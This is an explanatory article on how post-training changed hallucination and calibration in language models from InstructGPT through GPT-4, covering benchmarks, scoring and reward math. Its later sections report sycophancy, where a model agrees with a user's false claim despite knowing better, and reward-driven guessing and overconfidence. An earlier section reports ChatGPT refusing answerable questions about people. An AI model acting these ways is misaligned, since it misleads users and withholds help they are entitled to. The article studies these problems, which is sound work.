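# How fine-tuning and post-training changed hallucination in language models, from the first ChatGPT to late 2026

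## What hallucination is, how it is measured, and what post-training does

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a given text. Developers first fit the program to a very large body of text, a phase called pretraining, which produces a base model. Post-training is all the training that comes after, and it turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, a post-trained model, in November 2022, users soon noticed that its fluent answers contained invented facts and citations. A plausible false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. Such errors can have legal consequences. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay damages to a customer after the airline's support chatbot misstated its policy on bereavement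 fares.

Post-training can make hallucination rarer or more common, and developers have changed their methods considerably since 2022. It is hard to say how much these changes have affected error rates, because the published rates come from different tests and are calculated with different denominators.

### Two kinds of hallucination

The word came into use in machine translation, where Google researchers applied it in 2017 to output that had nothing to do with the source sentence. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) keeps some of that sense when it defines hallucinated content as "nonsensical or untruthful in relation to certain sources", and it distinguishes two kinds. In a closed-domain hallucination, the user tells the model to use only a supplied text, and the model adds something that the text does not support. The standard example is a summary that includes a detail the original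 article does not contain. An open-domain hallucination is a confident false statement about the world, made without any supplied text.

A closed-domain hallucination is a claim that the source does not support, whether or not the claim is true. A true detail added to a summary counts if the article does not support it, but a mistake repeated faithfully from the article does not. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) points out that a developer can compare summaries with their sources and discard those with unsupported claims, so there is no clear statistical reason why closed-domain errors must occur. To check an open-domain answer, someone has to find evidence, and there may be little of it for an obscure fact.

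Open-domain errors also have different origins. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2023) separates grounded errors, which repeat a fallacy from the training data (such as the claim that people use only 10% of their brains), from ungrounded errors, which have no basis in that data. The paper uses the word "hallucination" only for ungrounded fabricated text. Common usage covers both kinds, which seems reasonable, since both misinform the reader. But a test built around popular myths will measure a different kind of error from a test built around obscure dates.

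Neither usage implies that the model lies. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, noted that measuring honesty would require comparing a model's output with its "belief" about the right answer, and nobody can determine that belief from the model. They instead measured truthfulness, meaning whether the model's statements about the world are true. The tests described below do much the same.

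### From base model to assistant

In pretraining, a model learns to predict each next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. Training adjusts the model's weights, its many internal numbers, to make the token that actually came next more probable. The weights come to encode grammar, style and many facts. What the model can recall from them, without search or supplied documents, is called its parametric knowledge. The training objective measures how well the model predicts text, not whether the text is true, so errors remain where a fact is too rare to learn or a false claim is common. The objective also doesn't include helping the user. Ouyang and colleagues, who were building OpenAI's InstructGPT models, pointed out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions. A base model may continue a question with an answer or with five more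 questions, as in a quiz.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first step of post-training. People write example answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to reproduce them through further training. InstructGPT's set had about 13,000 prompts, far less data than a pretraining corpus. SFT teaches the model to respond to questions as an assistant would, at a certain length and in a certain tone. It also teaches the model when to answer. The model can learn abstention, which means declining to answer or admitting ignorance, if some of the examples say "I don't know", but it learns to answer outright if every example does so.

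Good example answers are slow to write, and people find it easier to say which of two answers is better. A reward model makes use of such judgements. Ouyang and colleagues showed their labelers between four and nine answers to the same prompt and asked for a ranking, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Training fits these numbers so that the gap between two answers predicts which one people prefer:

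probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the two answers. If they are equal, people should be equally likely to choose either answer. If r₁ is higher by 2, people should choose the first answer about 88% of the time. Truth affects the rewards only to the extent that the people comparing the answers notice errors and penalize them. Their judgments are also noisy. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

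In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant then trains against the reward model. The procedure draws a prompt x, lets the current model write an answer y, and scores the answer as

r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

where π(y|x) is the probability that the current model gives to the answer and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model, normally the one after SFT, gave to it. An algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely, and the cycle repeats over many prompts. The subtracted term is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. On average it equals β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become four times as probable as it was at the start loses about 0.14 of its reward.

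*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only for answers that resemble the ones people compared, so a language model that changes too much can get high rewards for text that nobody would like. The penalty also keeps answers varied, because training without it might reduce them to a few that score highly.

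The same paper, following earlier work, gives the exact solution to this trade-off. The ideal model gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β), so RLHF reweights answers that the starting model could already produce. If one answer's reward is higher than another's by β, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of about 2.7. Real training only approximates this ideal, but the formula suggests that training can easily make a true answer, or an "I don't know", common if the starting model already gives it occasionally. A fact with almost no probability at the start should mostly stay that way unless its reward is very large.

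Direct preference optimization (DPO) optimizes the same objective without a separate reward model and without requiring the model to write new answers during training. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula so that the ratio between an answer's probability under the current model and its probability under the starting model replaces the reward. Training then needs only a fixed set of answer pairs and a loss that favours the better answer in each pair. The method works the same way whether the better answer was picked by a person who likes confident prose or by a program that checks facts.

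Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with an automatic check, which may compare the final answer with a math problem's known solution or run code against tests. The check scores each attempt, for example as 1 or 0, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Developers use this method to produce reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. An exact check is harder to exploit than a reward model, but it misses errors it doesn't test for, so a response with the correct final number earns full reward even if its explanation contains a false claim. If the check gives 0 to both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, a guess can never score worse than abstaining.

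### What the main tests count

*TruthfulQA* is the oldest of the five tests that recur in this field. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote its 817 questions, which some people answer falsely because of a misconception, in 38 categories such as health, law and conspiracies. For example, one question asks what happens if you smash a mirror, and the misconception is that you get seven years of bad luck. They tested their first batch on GPT-3, OpenAI's large base model of 2020, and dropped the questions it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote 380 similar questions without testing them.

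An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replied "No comment" to every question would get a perfect score for truthfulness. Lin and colleagues therefore score informativeness separately, and the share of answers that are both true and informative is often the better measure. A person with web access and about two minutes per question gave 94% true answers, so small differences between scores near the top mean little.

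The TruthfulQA paper acknowledges that the benchmark does not cover specialised knowledge, long answers or extended conversation. Its questions do not come from real use. The test targets falsehoods that people repeat, so a good score is only weak evidence that a model does not invent dates or references. The questions have also been public since 2021, so later training data may contain them.

FActScore evaluates long answers, in which even one sentence can mix true and false information. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, asked models for biographies of 183 people of different nationalities, professions and degrees of fame. Annotators split each biography into atomic facts, short sentences that each carry one piece of information, and checked them against Wikipedia. A biography's score is the share of its atomic facts that Wikipedia supports, and a model's score is the average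 over the biographies it wrote. Irrelevant facts count against the score. Because the manual work cost about $4 per biography, the researchers also built an automatic version that looks up passages and has a language model judge each fact. They reported that its error in estimating a model's score was under 2%.

FActScore's average excludes biographies that a model declines to write, so it measures precision and ignores recall. A model can raise its score by refusing hard requests, or by writing three safe sentences when a reader wanted ten. FActScore counts a wrong birthplace and a wrong minor award as equally serious. Wikipedia is also an imperfect reference. When Min and colleagues rechecked 30 facts that annotators had marked as unsupported, they found three annotation mistakes and one case in which Wikipedia was inconsistent and wrong.

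SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, goes back to short answers. Each question asks for one fact and has a single answer that should not change over time, which makes grading easy. A grading model marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so abstentions are counted separately from errors. The question writers looked for questions that OpenAI's models of the time got wrong, so the error rate on SimpleQA is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use, where most questions are easier. SimpleQA also doesn't test whether a model that is reliable on one-line answers is reliable over a page of prose.

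PersonQA is OpenAI's internal set of questions about people, with answers taken from public facts. OpenAI uses it to report accuracy and a hallucination rate. The subject is narrow, and outsiders cannot inspect the questions or run the test on other companies' models because OpenAI has not published them. The figures are useful mainly for comparing one OpenAI model with another.

The newest test, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, the humanities, software and science. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed those that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models. The model gets no search tool or documents, so the test measures only parametric knowledge. The prompt instructs the model to answer only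 if it is confident and says that abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

These grades give three figures. Accuracy is the percentage of all questions that the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the total number of incorrect, partially correct and unattempted answers. The net score is the percentage of all questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly, so it runs from −100 to 100. Jackson and colleagues called it the Omniscience Index. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) renames it Net Score and removes questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores even though the models themselves have not changed.

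Like SimpleQA, AA-Omniscience asks hard questions with short answers, and it excludes the search tools that many people now use with these models. Its prompt also tells models that not answering is better than answering wrongly. Few users say this to an assistant, and a model that abstains properly when told to may guess without that instruction.

### The same hundred questions, scored five ways

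Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions. Model A gets 50 right and 45 wrong and abstains on 5. Model B gets 45 right and 15 wrong and abstains on 40. No answer is partially correct.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (right ÷ all questions) | 50% | 45% |
| Wrong ÷ all questions | 45% | 15% |
| Wrong ÷ questions attempted | 45/95 = 47% | 15/60 = 25% |
| Wrong ÷ questions not answered correctly (AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate) | 45/50 = 90% | 15/55 = 27% |
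| AA-Omniscience's net score | 50 − 45 = 5 | 45 − 15 = 30 |

A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy puts A first, although A gives three times as many wrong answers as B. B does better in every other row, but the size of the gap varies. Someone could truthfully report A's hallucination rate as 45%, 47% or 90%, depending on the denominator, so a rate is almost meaningless unless its denominator is given.

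AA-Omniscience's rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it lacks the right answer, but not how often it lacks the right answer. The rate can therefore rise even when a model improves. If B correctly answered 20 of the 40 questions it abstained on and nothing else changed, it would have 65 right answers, 15 wrong answers and 20 abstentions. Users would see more right answers and no more wrong ones, yet the rate would rise from 27% to 43% because the same 15 errors would be divided by 35 instead of 55. The net score would reflect the improvement better, rising from 30 to 50.

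Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer is worth 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −c, A scores 50 − 45c and B scores 45 − 15c. A scores higher when c is below 1/6, and B scores higher when it is above. c may be below 1/6 for someone who brainstorms names for a pub quiz and checks them anyway, but it is surely far higher in medicine or law. AA-Omniscience sets c at 1, a moderate choice.

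### Calibration

Abstention is useful only if the model abstains more often on questions it would otherwise get wrong. A model that would get 50 of 100 questions right if it answered them all will get about 30 right and 30 wrong if it abstains on 40 at random. Correct answers and errors both fall by about 20, so the net score, right minus wrong, stays at about zero. To do better, the model needs some signal of which answers are likely to be wrong.

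Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Of the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 70% confidence, about 70% are correct. Under AA-Omniscience's net score, an answer with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, so a well-calibrated model should answer when its confidence is above one half and otherwise abstain. An overconfident model that follows the same rule will answer many questions it should have abstained from.

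To see calibration, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and plot the share of right answers in each bin; perfect calibration gives a diagonal line. Expected calibration error turns the plot into one number. For each bin, take the gap between average confidence and the share right, ignoring the sign, then average the gaps with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it:

expected calibration error = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

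If a model gives 60 answers with an average confidence of 90% and 45 of them (75%) are right, that bin is off by 15 percentage points. If it also gives 40 answers with an average confidence of 60% and 24 of them (60%) are right, that bin is off by 0. The expected calibration error weights each bin by its share of the answers, so it is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 percentage points.

A low value doesn't guarantee that the model's confidence is useful. A model that is right 30% of the time and attaches 30% confidence to every answer has an error of zero, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust. The value also depends on how the researcher draws the bins, because overconfidence and underconfidence inside one bin can cancel out.

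Researchers measure a model's confidence in different ways. For its GPT-4 plots, OpenAI used multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability the model assigned to each of the options A, B, C and D. Other researchers ask the model to state a percentage in words, which can give a different result. Users normally see only the wording of the answer, and a model with well-calibrated probabilities over four options may still phrase every reply with the same assurance.

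## InstructGPT and the first ChatGPT, 2022

OpenAI was post-training GPT-3 for outside developers well before ChatGPT. In early 2021 it gave them a first InstructGPT model, trained only on example answers. In January 2022 it made models that had also gone through RLHF the default for software built on its service (OpenAI, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, 2022). Ouyang and colleagues published the method that March, and OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way later that year.

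### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues started from GPT-3 in three sizes, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters (weights). About 40 contractors, chosen by a screening test, wrote the example answers and most of the SFT prompts, and ranked the models' outputs. The comparisons covered 33,000 prompts, most of them from customers, and the reinforcement learning used 31,000, all from customers. Nearly half of the customers' prompts were requests for open-ended writing, such as stories or advertisements. Only about 15% were questions, so factual accuracy mattered in a fairly small part of what the labelers judged.

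One reward model with 6 billion parameters scored answers from models of all three sizes. The researchers set β, the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, to 0.02. They also mixed pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, because without it the models got worse at reading comprehension and translation.

The RLHF run for InstructGPT's largest model used less than 2% of the computation that GPT-3's pretraining had. OpenAI argued that so little training mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had and teaches few new ones. If that is right, InstructGPT had hardly any more facts to draw on than GPT-3, so any drop in false statements had to come from better use of the same knowledge.

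Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when ranking answers for training. For the final evaluation, they reversed this priority and told labelers to prefer the more truthful and harmless answer in most cases. Labelers could choose the other answer if it was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful, and if the task was not a high-stakes one such as medical or legal advice.

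The researchers said they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness, but they put helpfulness first in training. Otherwise they would have had to teach the model to refuse some requests, which raised design questions they had not settled, including how to keep it from refusing innocent requests too. The reward model therefore learned from rankings in which a helpful answer with an error could rank above a less helpful answer without one.

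### Fewer invented details

Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time. On closed-domain prompts, such as a request to summarize an article, they also marked whether each output contained made-up information. They found it in 41% of GPT-3's outputs and 21% of InstructGPT's. A summary with one invented detail counted the same as a summary with ten.

Two samples in the paper illustrate the change. One prompt supplied a news report on unemployment and asked for one good and one bad trend. GPT-3 continued the article instead of answering, adding new statistics and a quotation from an economist not mentioned in the report. InstructGPT wrote two vague bullet points. Another prompt asked for a shopping list based on a recipe that gave almost no quantities. GPT-3 wrote a baking instruction instead. InstructGPT wrote a list but made up amounts, including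 eight zucchini and a pound of beef.

Part of the fall from 41% to 21% may therefore have come from InstructGPT attempting the task where GPT-3 only continued the text. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that prompts written for InstructGPT probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Users still got fewer invented details, but this possibility makes the fall weaker evidence that InstructGPT was more careful with facts.

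The size of InstructGPT's gain on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, depends on whether people or an automatic grader scored the answers. Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but called the improvement in human ratings "small but significant". The automatic grader rated 69% of the largest model's answers as both true and informative, against 25% for GPT-3. In the paper's acknowledgments, Ouyang and colleagues thank two of TruthfulQA's creators for pointing out that the automatic scores overstated the gains. The smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size.

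### Did RLHF add hallucinations back?

GPT-3 is only one of the possible baselines. OpenAI had also trained a model on the example answers alone, and the results table in OpenAI's announcement of January 2022 sets all three side by side:

| Model | Closed-domain outputs with made-up information | TruthfulQA score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 41.4% | 22.4% |
| SFT only | 7.8% | 20.6% |
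| InstructGPT (SFT and RLHF) | 17.2% | 41.3% |

The model with SFT only hallucinated less than half as often as the one with RLHF, at 7.8% versus 17.2% in the table. (The paper gives 21% for InstructGPT instead of 17.2%. The reason is unclear, but both figures are well above 7.8%.) SFT may have removed most of the hallucinations, and RLHF may have brought some of them back. That would fit the training priorities, since labelers who put helpfulness first may have rewarded fuller answers that went beyond the source.

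But the comparison can't establish this, because RLHF didn't start from the SFT model in the table. Ouyang and colleagues trained that model for 16 passes through the example answers. They trained the starting model for RLHF for only 2 passes, with some pretraining text mixed in. These figures therefore don't show the hallucination rate just before RLHF began.

Length could also explain the gap. Suppose every claim in an answer has a 4% chance of being unsupported. An answer with two claims will then contain an unsupported one about 8% of the time, and an answer with five claims about 18% of the time, which is close to the difference in the table. There are signs that the SFT model gave short answers. The example answers it imitated were short, averaging 38 tokens for the prompts that contractors wrote. In a separate test of toxic language, the SFT model was the least toxic, and Ouyang and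 colleagues suspected that it might be giving very short or degenerate responses.

Labelers also preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to the SFT model's about 73% of the time. On TruthfulQA the order is reversed, with no gain from SFT alone and a large one after RLHF. The figures suggest that post-training as a whole made closed-domain hallucination rarer. They don't establish whether RLHF helped or hurt, and its effect may well differ between summaries and questions about the world.

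### Three reasons false answers were hard to fix

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It was fine-tuned from a model in the newer GPT-3.5 series, with conversations as training data. Trainers wrote both the user's part and the assistant's, using suggestions from a model, and then ranked alternative replies to train the reward model. OpenAI's launch post (2022) showed one benefit with a question about Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT replied that he had been very excited to be there. ChatGPT first pointed out that Columbus died in 1506, then described a hypothetical visit.

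In the post, OpenAI credited RLHF with "substantial reductions" in untruthful outputs but gave no error rate. It also warned that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible but wrong answers, and gave three reasons why this was hard to fix.

One problem was that reinforcement learning had no source of truth. If a user asks where a little-known chemist studied, one reply might give an invented university and year, while another says that the answer is uncertain. The reward model receives only the text of the two replies, and no step in the procedure checks the facts. If the trainers who ranked answers tended to favour specific ones, the invented reply gets the higher score. OpenAI noted that its trainers did prefer longer answers that looked more comprehensive. Careful trainers would have helped only in part, because a reward model also has to score answers to questions that no trainer has seen. It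 would need to have learned the correct date to penalize a false one in those answers. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters, so it probably held fewer facts than the 175-billion-parameter model whose answers it scored.

A slight bias in human rankings can have a large effect on the model. If people choose the fuller of two answers 52.5% of the time, the reward model will score it about 0.1 higher. With β at 0.02, as in InstructGPT, the ideal solution to the training objective multiplies the odds of the fuller answer by e⁵, or about 150. The effect in practice should be smaller, partly because of the added pretraining text, but the calculation suggests how a slight preference for comprehensive answers could become a strong habit. One remedy was to give rankers evidence to check, which OpenAI had tried in 2021 with WebGPT, a model that searched the web and cited its sources.

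Training a model to be more careful also made it decline questions that it could answer correctly. MIT Technology Review (2022) reported at the launch that ChatGPT would not answer questions about individual people. Such a rule prevents a model from inventing a birthplace for an obscure politician, but also from stating where Marie Curie was born. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT could also claim not to know an answer it had learned, then give it correctly when the question was slightly reworded.

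InstructGPT had already shown a milder form of this. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately and listed several possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told labelers to reward humility about uncertain claims. The reward model seems to have rewarded hedging in general, even where the answer was obvious.

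The last reason concerned supervised training. The ideal answer depends on what the model has already learned, but labelers can only write from their own knowledge. One InstructGPT prompt asked for a simple explanation of the "anxiety lump" that people feel under stress. The labeler's answer attributed it to muscular tension that keeps the glottis open, and a related feeling in the chest to the vagus nerve. If the model had learned this physiology in pretraining, the example taught it to use that knowledge, but otherwise the example taught it to state a precise mechanism without any basis. Conversely, a labeler who doesn't know who designed a town hall may write "I don't know", which teaches a model that has the architect's name in its weights to withhold it.

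The labeler cannot tell which of these lessons a model will learn from an example, and small and large models may learn different lessons from the same one. OpenAI's post gave no measurements to support this explanation. Researchers later tested it by fine-tuning models on facts that were new to the models.

### How often the early ChatGPT was wrong

Outside researchers produced the first good measurements in 2023. Min and colleagues asked ChatGPT and an updated InstructGPT for biographies of the 183 people in their human-checked FActScore test. On average, Wikipedia supported 58.3% of the atomic facts in ChatGPT's biographies and 42.5% of those in InstructGPT's. About 32% of the facts in ChatGPT's biographies lacked support and about 10% were irrelevant to the person, so the remainder was not all false.

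ChatGPT also wrote longer biographies, with an average of about 35 facts, against 26 for InstructGPT. Multiplying these averages by the shares above gives roughly 11 unsupported facts per biography for both models, but about 20 supported facts for ChatGPT and 11 for InstructGPT.

Abstention accounts for some of the difference in scores. ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the requests and InstructGPT declined 0.5%, probably because OpenAI had not trained InstructGPT to decline, as Min and colleagues suggested. FActScore excludes declined requests, which helps ChatGPT if it declined the hardest ones. Even if every declined biography counts as zero, ChatGPT averages 50.0% and InstructGPT averages 42.3%, so abstention alone does not explain ChatGPT's lead. The researchers did not test the base model behind either assistant, so their results do not show how much of that lead came from post-training.

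ChatGPT's score also varied widely by person, from about 80% for those mentioned most often in pretraining text to 16% for those mentioned least. Statements near the end of a biography were less reliable than those near the beginning, probably because the opening lines cover well-documented facts such as nationality and profession, and because early errors lead to later ones.

ChatGPT's lead over InstructGPT is more certain than its exact score. *OpenFActScore* (2025) compared three automatic checkers on biographies that Min and colleagues had released. ChatGPT scored 71.6%, 60.4% or 46.5%, depending on the checker, while InstructGPT scored 52.8%, 41.7% or 35.9%. ChatGPT scored higher with all three, but a claim that it was right about 58% of the time holds only for one set of people and one way of checking.

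References were a harder test, since an invented one is useless however plausible it looks. For *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023), Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT in April 2023 for short literature reviews on 42 topics typical of first-year university essays, such as the health effects of e-cigarettes and the original purpose of Stonehenge. They searched library catalogues, databases and publishers' websites for every work cited, and counted a reference as real if its title and authors roughly matched an existing work.

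GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, fabricated 55% of the 222 references it produced. The rate was 73% for journal articles and 23% for books. The fabricated articles nearly always named a real journal, which made them hard to spot. Of the references to real works, 43% had a substantive error such as a wrong date or volume number, so only about a quarter of all the references were both real and correct.

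The prompt demanded at least five scholarly sources, which may have led the model to invent some. A user who asks an open question may get no references, and so no invented ones. But students do make requests like this, and earlier studies of ChatGPT also found many invented references. Walters and Wilder counted 732 references across six of these studies, and 51% were invented. The rate in individual studies ranged from 17% to 94%, with the highest in a geography study of only 18 references.

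Invented references have since become rarer but have not disappeared. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, which used questions based on orthopaedic guidelines, found that 195 of 2,736 references (about 7%) were fabricated and that fewer than half were correct in every detail. The subject, prompts and browsing conditions differed from those of 2023, so the drop from 55% to 7% does not measure how much the model itself improved.

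## GPT-4 in 2023, with fewer false answers and worse calibration

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT. The technical report omits the model's size, its training data and most details of the training method, but an attached document on the model's risks, called a system card, describes how OpenAI trained GPT-4 to hallucinate less. The report also compares the finished model with its base model, which OpenAI's launch post for ChatGPT did not do.

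### Turning hallucinations into training data

OpenAI post-trained GPT-4 in the same stages as InstructGPT, but added comparison data that taught the reward model to mark down false statements.

To reduce open-domain errors, OpenAI collected ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as not factual, then gathered labelled comparisons and trained the reward model on them. The training data therefore included cases in which a fluent answer was rated lower because it was false. The method depends on users noticing errors, and few would notice a wrong birth year for an obscure chemist.

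For closed-domain errors, GPT-4 produced the data itself:

1. GPT-4 answers a prompt.
2. GPT-4 receives the prompt and the answer, with an instruction to list every hallucination. If it lists none, the procedure moves on without making a pair.
3. GPT-4 receives the list as well and rewrites the answer without the hallucinations.
4. GPT-4 checks the rewrite. If it finds nothing, the original and the rewrite become a comparison pair, with the rewrite as the better answer. Otherwise the procedure repeats, up to five times.

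The two answers in such a pair should differ mainly in the unsupported claims. That gives the reward model a clearer signal than ordinary rankings, where answers also differ in tone, length and helpfulness. The loop suits closed-domain errors because the prompt contains the text to check against. But if GPT-4 misses an error, it stays in the rewrite, and the reward model learns to give a higher score to an answer that contains it.

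### What improved

In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the company's latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding open-domain hallucinations and 29 points higher at avoiding closed-domain ones. The open-domain gain appeared across nine sets of deliberately difficult questions.

Both figures probably make GPT-4 look somewhat better than it was. OpenAI built its open-domain test from real answers that people had flagged as false. If many of those came from ChatGPT, the test concentrated on questions that GPT-3.5 was known to get wrong, and almost any new model would look better on them. For closed-domain errors, OpenAI used GPT-4 as a judge alongside human evaluators, and it may have missed the same errors it had missed when making the training pairs.

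On a multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, the GPT-4 base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and the large improvement came after RLHF. The system card gives an accuracy of about 60%, against 30% for an unidentified "earlier version". GPT-4 correctly answered that you can teach an old dog new tricks, but when asked for the surname of a guitarist called Elvis who was the son of an actor, it chose Presley instead of Perkins. OpenAI did not check whether its post-training data contained TruthfulQA questions, so some of the gain could come from the model having seen them.

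RLHF hardly changed GPT-4's average exam score. On the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams, the base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. Scores on individual exams changed more, but many of the exams were short. The fall from 90% to 77% in microeconomics, for example, was a difference of four questions out of 30.

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 differed in pretraining as well as post-training, so the gains of 19 and 29 points cannot be credited to post-training alone. The base and finished versions of GPT-4 share their pretraining, so the TruthfulQA and exam comparisons between them are better evidence of what post-training did. They suggest that post-training changed which answers the model gave much more than what it knew. They don't show which part of post-training was responsible, because only the finished version had SFT, RLHF, the hallucination data and the safety training, and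 the comparisons don't separate their effects.

### What got worse

OpenAI also plotted the calibration of both versions on a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The base model's probabilities for the four options closely matched how often those options were correct. After post-training they no longer did, and OpenAI wrote that post-training "hurts calibration significantly".

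*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that GPT-4 was still better calibrated than GPT-3.5 on questions from the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its chosen answer a probability of about 96%, it was right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar level of confidence.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* interprets OpenAI's plots as a trade-off in which post-training reduces hallucination but worsens calibration. It cautions that the plots cover multiple-choice questions, whereas its theory concerns generated text.

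### Why rewards distort confidence

A simple case shows how a model can come to give fewer false answers while its calibration gets worse. Suppose a base model is asked many questions, each with two plausible answers, A and B. It gives A the higher probability, and A is right on 60% of the questions and B on the other 40%. The model cannot tell on which questions B is right.

In pretraining, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that came next. If A comes next 60% of the time and B 40%, a model that gives A a probability of 60% has an average loss of 0.67. If it gives A 99%, the average rises to 1.85, because the loss is large whenever B comes next. The average loss is lowest at exactly 60%, so pretraining pushes the model towards calibrated probabilities.

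*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) generalizes this argument. One can multiply the probabilities of all the answers a model rates above a certain probability by a factor s, then rescale so that all the probabilities add up to one. If the model gives those answers too much probability in total, an s slightly below 1 reduces the loss, and if it gives them too little, an s slightly above 1 does. A model whose loss is already at a minimum can't be improved this way, so the total probability it gives those answers must be close to correct.

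Now train the same model with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it answers A with probability q, its average reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

This keeps rising until q reaches 1. At q = 0.6 the model is right 52% of the time, because it sometimes says B when A is right, or A when B is right. Raising q to 1 reduces false answers, since the model is then right 60% of the time. But it also ruins calibration, because the model now gives its answer a probability of 100%.

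The penalty for drifting from the starting model reduces this effect. With β at 0.1, the ideal solution to the RLHF objective raises the probability of A from 60% to about 92%, which is still far too confident. The model gets no credit for a probability of 60% from either this reward or a preference between two answers. Some later rewards train calibration directly by penalizing a wrong answer more than an abstention.

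The reward model can add a bias of its own. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng et al., 2024) found that reward models often favour answers that express high confidence, whether or not they are correct. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) summarizes the finding as showing that this bias teaches the assistant to be overconfident. That would explain assured wording quite well, but it explains OpenAI's plots less directly, because they used the probabilities of four answer letters and no wording.

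Preference training seems able to damage calibration even when the data doesn't reward confident prose. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared several ways of training a small model from Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight family. For classification tasks, its DPO pairs set the correct label against a randomly chosen wrong one, so a preference for a confident tone couldn't affect the data. SFT gave well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse. One would expect the DPO result because DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers widens and has no minimum at the true probability.

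### Sycophancy

Preference training can also produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with whatever the user appears to believe. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites Sharma and colleagues for the claim that RLHF can increase sycophancy, and says the model's confidence then follows the user's beliefs instead of the model's chance of being right.

This can cause a false answer even when the model has the right one in its weights. Suppose a user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks why the government chose it. One reply explains the choice, and another points out that the capital is Canberra. A rater who shares the mistake will prefer the first reply, and another rater may prefer it because it seems more responsive. If this happens often enough, the reward model learns to give agreement high scores. The trained model may then agree with the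 user, but still answer "Canberra" when asked neutrally what the capital is.

More knowledge would not fix this kind of error, and tests with neutrally worded questions, such as SimpleQA, will mostly miss it. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 could be "overly gullible in accepting obviously false statements from a user", and noted in the system card that sycophancy can worsen as models get larger. It did not report how often GPT-4 made this kind of error, so we don't know how many of the model's false answers came from it.

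Conversation can also bias confidence in the other direction. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a question with a proposed answer, placed either in the user's message or in the model's own earlier reply, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. On average, confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the same answer appeared as the model's own, depending on how they asked. If models always deferred to the user, confidence would have been higher for the user's answers. But the users only supplied an answer and did not argue for it, so we can't conclude much from the experiment about what happens when a user insists.

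### Does post-training still damage calibration?

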